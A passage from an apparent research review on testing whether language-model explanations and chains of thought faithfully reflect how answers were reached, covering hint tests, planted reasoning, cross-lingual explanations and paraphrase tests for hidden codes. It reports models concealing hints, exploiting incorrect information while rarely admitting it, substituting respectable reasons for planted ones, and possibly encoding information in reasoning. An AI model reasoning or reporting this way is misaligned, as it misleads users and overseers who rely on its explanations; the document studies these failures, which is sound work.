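The measure records whether an explanation cites a concept, but not the weight or direction the explanation gives it. The invented letter about age and cholesterol would probably get the same score as the explanation it distorts, because both cite the same two concepts. Simulatability is more likely to detect the difference, since the two texts lead readers to different predictions.

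Mayne and colleagues also object that changing one concept at a time misses how concepts work together. They tried Matton and colleagues' method on breast cancer records and found that it generated medically inconsistent patient records.

### Removing the cited evidence, or keeping only that

Some explanations highlight the parts of the input that supposedly mattered. DeYoung and colleagues proposed two tests for such highlights in 2020. Let *s*(*x*) be the probability that a model gives to its original answer on input *x*, and let *R* be the highlighted part:

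Comprehensiveness = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* without *R*)

Sufficiency = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*R* alone)

A high score is good for comprehensiveness, but *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) notes that a low score is good for sufficiency. Suppose a model rates a patient as high risk with a probability of 0.90 and highlights the sentence giving her age. Without that sentence, the probability falls to 0.30, so comprehensiveness is 0.60. With that sentence alone, the probability is 0.85, so sufficiency is 0.05. The highlighted sentence therefore mattered to the answer and was nearly enough to produce it.

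The two tests can disagree when more than one factor is enough to produce the same answer. Suppose a patient's age and a previous heart attack would each produce a high rating without the other. An explanation that cites only age would look unfaithful on the first test, because removing age doesn't change the rating, and faithful on the second, because age alone is enough to produce it.

Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, applied the same idea to the factors that chatbots say they relied on. Models either matched a client with one of 13 financial advisors or rated the risk of a prompt from 1 to 5. They also named, in order, the three factors that had influenced them most. For each factor *f*, the researchers measured:

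Necessity(*f*) = share of trials in which the answer changes when only *f* changes

Sufficiency(*f*) = share of trials in which the answer stays the same when *f* remains and the other changeable information goes

The study tested eight set-ups, including GPT-5.4 at four levels of reasoning effort, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The order in which models listed their factors agreed only partly with the measured scores. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship, the average correlation for choosing an advisor was 0.35 for both necessity and sufficiency. For rating prompts, it was 0.43 for necessity and 0.58 for sufficiency.

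Models also left out important factors. In 58% of the advisor responses, at least one uncited factor scored higher than the weakest of the three cited ones, whichever measure was used. For risky prompts, the figures were 26% for necessity and 9% for sufficiency. The two tasks aren't directly comparable, though. Each client profile had 18 factors, so 15 went uncited, while each prompt contained only three or four risks, which usually left one uncited at most. Each score also came from just three trials, so with 15 uncited factors, one could sometimes outscore a cited factor by chance.

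More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 choose which factors to cite. The share of advisor responses that omitted a more sufficient factor fell from 76% with no reasoning to 40% at the highest setting. The ranking of the cited factors didn't improve as steadily, so a model can get better at choosing factors without getting much better at ranking them.

### Inputs that fit the explanation

These sufficiency tests need an explanation that picks out pieces of the input, and most prose explanations don't. For example, "her age outweighs her good test results" is not a piece of a patient's record that can be kept while the rest is deleted. *What LLMs explain is not what they believe* (Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath, ICML 2026) extends sufficiency to such explanations. The ICML website also lists the paper under an earlier title, *Sufficiency is Relative*.

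In the test Nguyen and colleagues describe, a model first answers a question and explains its answer. The same model then reads the explanation and invents other inputs that could have the same explanation. It answers those too, and the researchers compare the new answers with the original one. If the explanation contains enough information to account for the original answer, the invented inputs should receive similar answers.

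Whether an explanation is sufficient depends on the population of inputs. Suppose a model rates everyone over 70 as high risk except competitive athletes, and explains one rating by saying "the patient is over 70". In a clinic that never sees athletes, the explanation is sufficient because every patient who fits it gets the same rating. It is insufficient at a sports clinic, where some patients over 70 are competitive athletes and get a different rating. Nguyen and colleagues proved more generally that if a model's output can vary among inputs that share an explanation, that explanation can be sufficient for one population of inputs and insufficient for another.

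The researchers let the model choose the inputs because this reflects its own beliefs about what might fit the explanation. They considered this a favourable setting for the model, but the explanations were still generally insufficient. Scores were only weakly correlated with model size or accuracy.

An explanation can score well on sufficiency alone without explaining anything. For example, given "This patient is clearly at high risk", a model would invent high-risk patients and rate them as high risk. NSG avoids this problem by giving the predictor the original answer in both conditions.

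### Planting a hint

Researchers can also introduce a known influence on the model's answer, so they know what a faithful explanation should mention. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint towards a different answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint in its reasoning, they count the reasoning as unfaithful.

Turpin and colleagues made this approach well known in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, the correct answer to every worked example in the prompt was "A". The models of the time became more likely to answer "A" to the new question, but their written reasoning didn't mention the pattern.

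*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) applied the test to models that write long chains of thought. According to *The Explainability Trap* (2026), a blog post summarising this Anthropic research, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints 25% of the time on average. The post also reports that when models had an incentive to exploit incorrect information, they did so more than 99% of the time and mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

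In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) reproduced the pattern with three small models. They hinted at an answer through a Stanford professor's opinion, hidden-looking metadata or black squares beside the options. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the test classified its chain of thought as unfaithful at least 80% of the time for every combination of model, dataset and hint.

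But they argue that a chain of thought that omits the hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful, because every explanation leaves something out. Two further experiments partly support this view.

The first paper applied other tests to the chains that had failed. One test replaces the whole chain with three dots, another makes the model unlearn one reasoning step, and both check whether the answer changes. Related tests paraphrase the chain before the model answers. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the chains that the researchers could assess passed the unlearning test. But these tests measure whether the reasoning affected the answer, not whether it described everything else that did. A chain that gives a convincing argument for the professor's answer without mentioning the professor could pass them and still mislead readers.

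In the second experiment, the models tried each question 128 times. Zaman and Srivastava estimated the chance that at least one of *k* chains would mention the hint:

faithful@*k* = average over questions of [1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)]

*n* is the number of attempts that gave the hinted answer, *c* is the number of those that mentioned the hint, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. When the hint was the professor's opinion, Gemma 3 4B came close to 0.9 at *k* = 16, while the other two models stayed below 0.5. Extra attempts made little difference when the hint was metadata or black squares.

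The result for Gemma shows that the model can mention the professor, but a user normally reads only one explanation. A model that mentioned the hint in 13% of its chains on every question would have an 89% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. Measures that require only one success in several attempts therefore give higher scores than a single attempt would, for explanations as well as answers.

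Zaman and Srivastava also found that part of a hint's influence can pass through a chain of thought that never mentions it, so the reasoning in such cases helps determine the answer rather than just justifying it afterward. Omitting the hint still matters because the hint changed the answer. A reader who doesn't know about the professor can't predict that the model would answer differently if the professor changed his mind. A failed hint test is good evidence that an explanation omits a decisive cause, but it doesn't show that the rest of the explanation is false.

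### When hints stop working

Hint tests are also limited because they count only the cases in which the hint changes the answer, and Mayne and colleagues report that hints change newer models' answers less often. If hints change 300 of a model's answers to 1,000 questions, researchers can estimate fairly precisely how often its explanations mention that influence, but if they change only 10, a single explanation moves the result by ten percentage points. Those few cases may also be unusual. Mayne and colleagues call this the vanishing signal problem, and it also affects tests that look for reasoning errors.

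Hint experiments are also narrow. Karvonen and colleagues note that they involve one known cue and one expected change in behaviour, whereas real behaviour can have many causes that nobody planted. A model could learn to mention when a professor's opinion influenced its answer without becoming any more likely to mention when a candidate's sex influenced its hiring decision.

When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it wrote in the model's system card, a report on its capabilities and safety, that it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness", as Mayne and colleagues point out. Anthropic has released several newer models since then, so the statement may not reflect what developers measure now.

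### Planting the reasoning itself

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, put the hint inside the model's chain of thought. They used 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Einstein normally appeared on that list more than 99% of the time. They inserted text at the start of the reasoning saying that the model should avoid Einstein, and the model continued as if it had written the text itself.

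Some planted reasons were absurd, for example that Einstein was human and the model hated humans. Others were plausible, for example that pseudoscientific groups had misused his name. After the model produced its list, the researchers asked why Einstein wasn't on it. An answer counted as an acknowledgement only if it gave the planted reason and presented it as the model's own.

| Model | Expected item still listed: absurd reason | Expected item still listed: plausible reason | Reason acknowledged: absurd | Reason acknowledged: plausible |
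|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The planted text strongly affected the lists, so these chains of thought did influence the answers. The explanations afterwards were much less reliable. Models often gave a respectable reason, such as wanting a range of scientific fields, instead of the planted one.

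Qwen3-235B acknowledged plausible reasons 71% of the time, so it was often able to report what had influenced it. It acknowledged absurd reasons much less often, which suggests that its explanations also depend on how acceptable the reason sounds. Hao and colleagues found internal activity associated with sycophancy and deception when models gave substitute reasons, but this correlation doesn't prove that the models intended to deceive.

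Some of the acknowledgement rates may be too low. The paper reports 30,000 follow-up questions, the same as the number of responses with planted reasoning, so it seems that models were also asked about lists that still contained the expected item. A model can't properly explain why it left out something it included. If DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgements all came from lists without the item, its rate for plausible reasons would rise from 35% to about 63%. Its rate for absurd reasons would rise only from 5% to 7%, so the main finding would still hold.

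### Faithful, or only consistent?

Almost all of these tests compare some of a model's outputs with others. Parcalabescu and Frank (2024) argue in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-Consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that many supposed tests of faithfulness therefore measure self-consistency. An explanation may be consistent with all of a model's outputs and still misdescribe how the model produced them.

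Two models might agree on every patient's rating, although one adds up risk factors and the other recalls similar patients from its training. If both explain a rating by saying "I added up the risk factors," tests based on their answers would give the two explanations identical scores, even though the second is false. Jacovi and Goldberg identified an assumption that rules this case out, that models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that the assumption is hard to apply even to one language model, since the same input can produce different answers on different runs and removing a comma can change the result.

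Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure compares how much each part of the input contributes to the answer with how much it contributes to the explanation. They describe it as also measuring self-consistency. Nguyen and colleagues object that this kind of test never assesses the explanation's content. For example, a rating and its explanation, "the rating has nothing to do with the patient's age", might both depend heavily on the age in the record. The contributions could then match even though the explanation is false.

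Defenders of behavioural tests can reply that consistency with behaviour is worth measuring, provided the test checks a claim that could turn out to be wrong. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) tests counterfactual explanations this way. For instance, a model that has rejected a job applicant edits the résumé so that it would accept the applicant. The same model then judges the edited résumé in a new session, without seeing its earlier answer. If it still rejects the applicant, its account of what would change its decision was wrong, regardless of how it reached that decision internally. How often models passed depended on the model, the task and the type of explanation.

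Karvonen and colleagues define an explanation as a claim about behaviour that experiments can test, and Pawar and colleagues say explicitly that they don't recover a model's internal reasoning. A testable claim about behaviour may be enough for a doctor who wants to know how the model will treat the next patient. It is less reassuring for someone who worries that the model will behave differently in untested situations, because two decision processes that agree on every tested input can disagree on a new one.

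The objection therefore matters more for good scores than for bad ones. Suppose a model chooses between two candidates for a nursing job, and its explanation is that sex played no part. If swapping the candidates' sexes reverses the choice, the explanation is wrong under any definition of faithfulness. But if the choice stays the same, the explanation has passed only one test on one pair of candidates. Researchers can strengthen that result by testing more varied inputs, but they still won't have directly observed how the model decided.

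## Can an explanation get worse while the answer stays the same?

Suppose a doctor asks a model about a 74-year-old patient, then rewords the question and asks again. The model gives a high rating both times, but its first explanation gives age as almost the whole reason, while its second gives age and cholesterol equal weight. The second explanation may be less faithful, or the model may have relied more on cholesterol the second time.

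### What could a changed explanation mean?

The table assumes that the first explanation was faithful and shows four things that could happen after the doctor rewords the question.

| Second explanation | What the second rating depends on | Effect on faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| "Her age accounts for nearly all of it" | Almost entirely age | None, because only the words changed |
| "Age and cholesterol count equally" | Age and cholesterol equally | None, because the model decided differently and the explanation reflects that |
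| "Age and cholesterol count equally" | Almost entirely age | Loss of faithfulness |
| The first explanation again, word for word | Age and cholesterol equally | Loss of faithfulness, even though the text is the same |

The last row could happen if the model has a stock phrase about age that it uses for every elderly patient.

Comparing the two explanations can't show whether the model started relying on cholesterol. Researchers would have to test faithfulness separately for each wording, for example by changing the patient's age and cholesterol one at a time. If lowering cholesterol reduces the rating only with the second wording, the model used cholesterol differently under the two wordings. If lowering cholesterol barely changes the rating with either wording, the second explanation is less faithful than the first.

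Researchers also need to know how much a model's text varies when the prompt stays the same. Jiang and colleagues had 42 models respond repeatedly to 30 open-ended prompts and four paraphrases of each. The average similarity was 0.821 between responses to the same prompt and 0.781 between responses to different paraphrases. Most of the variation therefore occurred even without rewording, at least for this kind of request.

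Evidence from inside the model could also help, such as circuits, which are sets of internal components that account for a particular behaviour. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that a circuit that explains a model's behaviour on one variant of a task often fails on another, and that in some pairs neither circuit worked for the other variant. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports more continuity. When the researchers paraphrased prompts that asked models to rate text, the old and new circuits always shared more than 45% of their combined components. This suggests that a paraphrase can leave part of the decision process intact, but a 45% overlap is too low to show that the process stayed the same.

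Explanations that a program calculates can also change while the answer stays the same. *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (2026) scored the stability of the word-importance patterns behind a model's predictions. For BERT, an older type of language model, the score on film reviews fell from 0.110 to 0.095 after paraphrasing. Newer models may be more stable. In *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (2026), the five most important words before and after small input changes overlapped by 0.85 to 0.89 for models such as Llama and Qwen, compared with about 0.6 for BERT and a close relative. These scores measure stability, so they don't show whether the new explanation is less faithful than the old one.

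An explanation can also read worse without becoming less faithful. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) suggests that this may happen when developers compress a model by storing its numbers less precisely. The hypothesis is that small numerical errors disturb the model's wording more than its decision.

### Explaining a Hindi text in English

The most direct evidence of a loss of faithfulness comes from *Lost in Interpretation* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether the language of an explanation affects its faithfulness. For example, a company might receive messages in Hindi but want explanations in English for its analysts.

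One study used two fairly small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and machine-translated three English test sets into Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Bengali. The tasks were deciding whether one sentence follows from another (e-SNLI), checking facts (FEVER) and recognising hate speech (HateXplain). For each text, each model gave an answer, copied one to three pieces of evidence from the text, and wrote a short explanation. The evidence was in the language of the text, but the explanation was either in that language or in English.

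The researchers then tested the evidence for comprehensiveness, the share of answers that change when the evidence is hidden, and sufficiency, the share that stay the same when everything else is hidden. High scores are good on both, unlike in the version of these measures based on probabilities. The table shows Qwen's results on e-SNLI when the explanation switched from the language of the text to English.

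| Language of the text | Answer accuracy | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Agreement with human-marked evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 81.1% → 80.6% | 0.719 → 0.461 | 0.253 → 0.387 | 0.417 → 0.467 |
| Arabic | 81.8% → 81.4% | 0.659 → 0.484 | 0.279 → 0.402 | 0.500 → 0.538 |
| Bengali | 79.4% → 78.9% | 0.488 → 0.419 | 0.398 → 0.451 | 0.375 → 0.507 |
| Chinese | 82.3% → 81.9% | 0.577 → 0.507 | 0.341 → 0.409 | 0.597 → 0.516 |

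For Hindi, hiding the evidence the model cited changed 72% of its answers when it explained them in Hindi, but only 46% when it explained them in English. Accuracy was just half a percentage point lower with English explanations. In one example, it was raining, so a woman took an umbrella, and the model correctly concluded both times that she used it because of the rain. When explaining in Hindi, the model cited both the rain and the taking of the umbrella, and hiding them changed its answer. Its evidence was worse when explaining in English, because it cited only the rain, and hiding that did not change the answer.

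Even so, for three of the four languages, the evidence agreed more closely with what people had marked as important. Banerjee and colleagues also had bilingual raters score a sample of the explanations for how convincing they were, and the scores correlated with this agreement at 0.67. The English explanations may therefore have seemed more plausible as they became less faithful, although the correlation alone doesn't show that the raters preferred them.

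The results differed in Chinese, where agreement fell along with comprehensiveness for Qwen on e-SNLI and for both models on FEVER. In those cases the evidence became less faithful without looking more plausible. But Llama's agreement on Chinese e-SNLI texts rose from 0.129 to 0.379, the largest increase in the study, so Chinese alone doesn't explain the exception.

Comprehensiveness fell in all 24 combinations of task, language and model, and 19 of the drops were statistically significant. The steepest relative drop was for Qwen on Hindi fact-checking, from 0.579 to 0.101. For hate speech, agreement with people rose in only half of the combinations. In one Chinese example, the model cited a slur when explaining in Chinese but cited only more general hostility when explaining in English. Of the two, only the slur changed the answer when hidden.

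### How strong is the evidence of a loss?

Sufficiency rose in all 24 combinations, which would normally count in favour of the English explanations. Banerjee and colleagues argue that the two changes together indicate rationalisation after the fact, because the model cites evidence that would support the answer but wasn't needed for it. That is plausible, but a text with several good reasons for one answer would produce the same scores. Even at the higher Hindi figure, the evidence alone preserved the answer only 39% of the time.

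A difference in length probably isn't the cause. If the model had cited less text when explaining in English, hiding that text should have changed fewer answers and showing it alone should have preserved fewer, but showing it alone preserved more.

It is harder to rule out that the model decided differently, because the request for English comes before the answer and could affect how the model reaches it as well as which evidence it chooses. Researchers could check by hiding the same words under both prompts. If the words that mattered with a Hindi explanation still mattered with an English one, the model probably decided in a similar way but chose worse evidence. Either way, the evidence was less necessary to the answer it came with, so the explanation was less faithful by this measure.

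Banerjee and colleagues also reworded the instructions in five ways while keeping the explanation in the same language. For Hindi, comprehensiveness typically varied by about 0.03, compared with the drop of 0.258 from switching to English. Ordinary paraphrasing of the instructions therefore had little effect on average faithfulness. They describe the effect of language as roughly ten times that of wording, but this holds only for the largest drops. For Chinese and Bengali on the same task, the drop was only about twice the variation between wordings.

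The study also sorts individual cases into patterns, but the percentages are hard to reconcile with its main results. On e-SNLI, comprehensiveness supposedly fell in 63% of Qwen's cases and rose in 19%, which would mean an average drop of about 44 points, but the main results show an average drop of 14.

The tests cover only the copied evidence. They don't check whether the English sentences describe the decision accurately, so the result shows a loss of faithfulness in one part of the explanation.

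Models may not explain themselves best in English. In five of six comparisons, comprehensiveness was higher for Hindi texts explained in Hindi than for English texts explained in English. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) similarly reports that chains of thought become more faithful in languages with less training text. A model that is weaker in a language may depend more on each piece of evidence or reasoning, which would raise such scores. That possibility matters less when comparing two explanations of the same Hindi text, as Banerjee and colleagues did.

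### Worked examples, prompts and training

Developers can also affect explanations through the examples in a prompt, the order of the answer and explanation, and the way they train the model. In *Towards Transparent Reasoning*, McMillan, Dominici and colleagues (2025) compared these choices for GPT-4.1-mini and two Llama models, using 20 questions from BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, and 20 from MedQA, a set of medical licensing exam questions. They scored faithfulness with Matton and colleagues' correlation between the concepts that affect an answer and those that explanations cite.

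The best number of worked examples varied by model. On BBQ, GPT-4.1-mini scored highest with none, Llama-70B with three and Llama-8B with ten. On MedQA, Llama-8B got 44% of the questions right both with no examples and with three, but its faithfulness score was 0.286 with none and 0.143 with three. That difference could easily be due to chance, because the 90% confidence intervals overlap heavily (−0.01 to 0.585 with none and −0.131 to 0.442 with three).

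The source of the examples may also matter. On BBQ, Llama-70B scored 0.692 with examples it wrote itself and 0.611 with examples by GPT-4.1-mini. On MedQA, its score rose from 0.146 with its own examples to 0.237 with GPT-4.1-mini's, while accuracy barely changed.

The next table compares four kinds of prompt, each with three worked examples. The figures are faithfulness scores, with MedQA accuracy in brackets. BBQ has no accuracy figures because its questions are ambiguous.

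| Prompt | GPT-4.1-mini, BBQ | Llama-70B, BBQ | Llama-8B, BBQ | GPT-4.1-mini, MedQA | Llama-70B, MedQA | Llama-8B, MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason, then answer | 0.509 | 0.692 | 0.649 | 0.205 (94%) | 0.146 (74%) | 0.143 (44%) |
| Answer, then explain | 0.419 | 0.530 | 0.607 | 0.063 (79%) | 0.145 (70%) | 0.418 (41%) |
| Reason first, answer in a separate step | 0.254 | 0.400 | 0.621 | 0.131 (84%) | 0.093 (71%) | 0.201 (50%) |
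| See key details only on request | 0.561 | 0.570 | 0.597 | 0.175 (86%) | 0.120 (61%) | 0.253 (45%) |

McMillan and colleagues conclude that prompting affects faithfulness substantially while accuracy stays comparatively stable. But when GPT-4.1-mini had to answer MedQA questions before explaining, its faithfulness score fell by more than half and its accuracy fell by 15 points, so this isn't a clear case of a worse explanation with the same answer. The prompts also affected models differently. Answering first nearly tripled Llama-8B's faithfulness score on MedQA.

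Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow users' requests, was associated with higher faithfulness on MedQA. Llama-70B scored 0.217 with tuning and 0.084 without it, and Llama-8B scored 0.286 with tuning and 0.019 without it. Accuracy was also higher with tuning, by 15 points for Llama-70B and 4 points for Llama-8B. The researchers warn that some of the gain in faithfulness may come from the measurement, because the untuned models wrote long, confusing explanations that were harder for another model to assess.

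They also suggest that faithfulness tends to fall as accuracy rises. This is true across the three models on MedQA without examples, but three models are too few to establish a trend, and the tuned models had both higher accuracy and higher faithfulness.

Each test had only 20 questions, so most of the confidence intervals extend about 0.3 on either side of the score and overlap heavily. There could still be a real difference between settings. The models answered the same questions under each setting, so a question-by-question comparison would be more sensitive, but McMillan and colleagues don't report one.

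The score can also mislead because it is a correlation, which ignores the overall size of effects. An explanation that cites many concepts often can score well even if none of them affected the answer much. The study therefore gives a good reason to test how prompts affect faithfulness, but it doesn't show that any particular prompt reduces it.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tests this more directly by having models edit an input to change their own decision, as in the earlier example of the rejected job applicant. When prompts guided the models with a rationale, their edits were smaller and closer to what people would have marked as important, but changed the models' decisions less often. As in the Hindi results, the explanations looked more human but were less faithful.

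A prompt can also make a model write much more about why its reasoning matters without making it rely on that reasoning much more. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested a prompt that asked DeepSeek-V3.2 to say why each step of its reasoning was necessary. The average number of steps rose from 12.3 with the standard prompt to 17.6, but the share of steps that the answer depended on rose only from 14.1% to 15.4%. A different prompt raised the share from 11.9% to 20.6%, but accuracy fell from 95% to 76%. The paper concludes that prompting can't create faithfulness, which is a strong claim to base on two prompts and 100 examples from one task.

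### New words, same code

Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, made small changes to 50 programming problems and checked whether models changed their solutions. One problem asks for the number of segments in a text, where a segment is an unbroken run of characters other than spaces. They replaced "characters" with increasingly obscure terms, including "phonemes" (units of sound) and "morphemes" (units of meaning). All six models still wrote code that split the text at spaces, and it still passed the original tests.

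For the three models that produced written reasoning, the researchers also measured how much the reasoning changed from its original version as the terms changed, using the distance between the embeddings of the two texts. A distance of 0 means the texts are the same, and the researchers describe 0.30 as noticeably different to a reader. More than half of the explanations with a distance of 0.30 or more still came with code that passed the original tests.

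They interpret this as models describing a new task while reusing an old solution, which would make the explanations unfaithful. But an embedding distance only compares one explanation with another. It doesn't measure whether either matches how the model wrote the code, so the first explanation could have been unfaithful and the second an improvement.

The one explanation quoted from this problem illustrates the difficulty. It describes a segment as a run of "non-space characters (morphemes)", which repeats the new term but treats it as another word for characters. That matches how the code works. If the model misunderstood the question, that would be an error in the solution rather than an unfaithful explanation.

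The tests are inconclusive. Ismailov and Asanova acknowledge that passing the original tests shows only that the code still solves the original problem, not that it solves the changed one. Two programs can also pass the same tests using different methods. Some changes may not have required new code. For example, splitting a text at its spaces gives the same number of segments whether the question mentions characters or "glyphs".

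The study also does not compare its results with repeated answers to the same question, so some of the movement may be random. Replacing the function's name with a neutral one alone produced a typical distance of about 0.24, before any obscure terms appeared.

Researchers would have to compare each explanation with the code to find a loss of faithfulness. If a model claims to count morphemes, they could run its program on the word "unhappiness", which has three morphemes but no spaces. A result of 1 would show that the explanation misdescribes the program. Without such a check, the finding shows only that an explanation's wording can change a lot while the code still passes the same tests.

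### A tool that changes nothing

*LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026) studies what models report about their own state while they work on a task. The premise of the test is that a report should not change if the situation is described in more soothing language but stays the same. These reports are not explanations of an answer, but they raise the same question of whether a change in the text reflects a change in the model.

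Four models (GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4) had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt with a new error message. At every step, they described their state in a few words and rated their strain from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). They could also use a tool described as relieving strain by resetting their internal state, but it only returned a message saying that the reset was complete.

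After models used the tool, their reported strain fell by an average of 1.17 points, although the task remained impossible. To test whether using any tool would have the same effect, Szeider gave models a neutral tool in other runs that supposedly checked the system's status.

| Model | Change in reported strain after the "relief" tool | Change after the neutral tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | −0.38 | −0.08 |
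| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.48 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.52 | −0.30 |
| Grok 4 | −1.38 | −0.57 |

Models chose when to use the tools, so they might have used them when their ratings were unusually high and likely to fall anyway. Ratings dropped more after the relief tool than after the neutral tool, which suggests that this doesn't fully explain the drop. For GPT-5.1, though, the difference between the tools was not statistically significant. Its ratings were already low, which left less room for a drop.

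Szeider then tried to separate the effects of the tool's description and its message. With the soothing description and a plainer message, reported strain fell by 1.29 points, about as much as when both were soothing. With a plainer description and the soothing message, the drop was smaller in Claude and Grok, similar in Gemini and absent in GPT-5.1. But the plainer texts still mentioned a reset, so neither was fully neutral.

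In another condition, the instructions stated that the soothing language was cosmetic and that models should report only on their progress. Gemini's and Grok's ratings still fell significantly after they used the tool. Claude stopped using the tool, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely for a reliable comparison.

Szeider points out that the description may have changed the models' internal state, and that the reports may accurately reflect that change. He compares this to a patient who takes a sugar pill, feels less pain, and truthfully reports it. The more obvious interpretation is that the reports are unfaithful, because models produce what the description leads a reader to expect.

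The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities because it controlled the task but not the model's internal state. It does show that a lower strain rating is poor evidence of progress, since all 200 runs failed. Developers who want to know whether a model is succeeding would do better to check its work.

### Degraded, or only different?

| Source | Did researchers test faithfulness after the change? | Did the answers stay the same? | Best reading |
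|---|---|---|---|
| Banerjee and colleagues | Yes, for the copied evidence | Accuracy barely changed | Degraded faithfulness |
| *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* | Yes | The models explained decisions they had already made | Degraded faithfulness |
| McMillan and colleagues | Yes, on 20 questions per test | Accuracy changed in some settings | Possible degradation, but too uncertain to establish |
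| *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (request to justify each step) | Yes | Not the focus of the comparison | Mostly variation in wording |
| Ismailov and Asanova | No | Much of the code still passed the original tests | Variation in wording |
| Szeider | Not against the model's internal state | Every run failed the task | Variation in reports, with faithfulness unknown |

Banerjee and colleagues give examples in which the answer stayed the same but the evidence got worse. To find out how often this happens, researchers would have to compare the faithfulness of a model's explanations only on questions it answers identically under both prompts. Stable accuracy is not enough because, as with paraphrased questions, it can hide changes in individual answers.

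## What is lost when an explanation is itself reworded?

Rewording a chain of thought before the model answers can change the answer, so researchers can check whether it does. If they reword an explanation after the model has answered, they have to compare the two versions or test what a reader can still learn from the new one.

### Rewording a chain of thought

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used paraphrasing to look for hidden codes. A model might store information in the punctuation or wording of its chain of thought that helps it answer correctly but that human readers wouldn't notice. A paraphrase should keep the reasoning and destroy the code, so the model's accuracy should fall if it relied on one.

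The team tested a model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, on subjects such as school science, algebra and logic. Its chains of thought averaged four sentences. A language model reworded the first sentence of a chain, then the first two, and so on. It was not shown the question, to keep it from steering the text towards the right answer. The tested model then continued the reasoning from the reworded opening and gave its answer. The researchers avoided rewording whole chains because the last sentences almost always state the answer, and the tested model would have repeated it.

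Accuracy was nearly the same with the reworded openings as with the original ones on almost all the tasks. The benefit of writing out the reasoning therefore probably didn't come from a code hidden in the wording.

The result is limited because the test measured overall accuracy, which can hide changes in individual answers. The tested model also wrote the rest of each chain itself, so those sentences could still have contained a code. And a result for four-sentence chains from 2023 may not hold for current models, which can reason at much greater length.

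The rewording wasn't always exact either. In the paper's printed example, the original conclusion is that the only similarity between light and sound is that both are waves. The reworded conclusion is that they are similar because both are waves, without the "only".

### An ignored chain also passes

A model that ignores its chain of thought would pass this test, since rewording text that has no influence can't change the answer. Lanham and colleagues therefore also had a language model rewrite one sentence of the reasoning to contain an error, and the tested model continued from there. If the answer changed, the tested model was probably using its reasoning.

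One problem concerns an invented people, 30% of whom own a TV. Of those owners, 24% have at least four. In its original reasoning, the model multiplied the two percentages and got the correct answer, 7.2%. When the inserted sentence gave the second percentage as 20%, the model got 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%.

The table shows results for four of the eight sets. The last column converts the paper's summary measure into the approximate share of answers that changed, averaged over the places where the mistake could appear.

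| Questions | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Answers changed by an inserted mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 52% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 31% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 59% | 63% | 20% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 7% |

On ARC Easy, the model got 96% right with or without reasoning, and mistakes in the reasoning rarely changed its answers, so stable accuracy after a paraphrase means very little there. It means much more on AQuA, because mistakes changed about half the answers, which shows that the model was using the reasoning. Rewording that reasoning still made little difference to accuracy.

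A model may still have used its reasoning if its answer stays the same after a mistake, because it could have corrected the mistake. Neither test can reveal an influence on the answer that the reasoning leaves out.

### The same test as a measure of robustness

Yeo, Satapathy and colleagues (2024), in *How Interpretable are Reasoning Explanations from Prompting Large Language Models?*, ran a similar test but interpreted it differently. They had GPT-3.5 reword the reasoning of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and counted how often the answer changed. They treated a low rate as a sign of robustness, meaning that small variations in an explanation don't change the model's decision. They accept that the test also relates to faithfulness, because similar reasoning in the same model should lead to the same conclusion.

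If an answer changes, Lanham and colleagues' approach would suggest that the wording contained hidden information, whereas Yeo and colleagues would conclude that the model is easily distracted. The paraphrase might also have changed the meaning, in which case the model would be right to change its answer. The change alone doesn't show which of these happened.

The team had the model write ten chains of reasoning for each question in StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer. They then compared ways of choosing one chain as the explanation.

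| How the team chose the chain | Answers flipped by a paraphrase | Answers flipped by an inserted mistake |
|---|---|---|
| At random, among chains that led to the most common answer | 6.1% | 62.2% |
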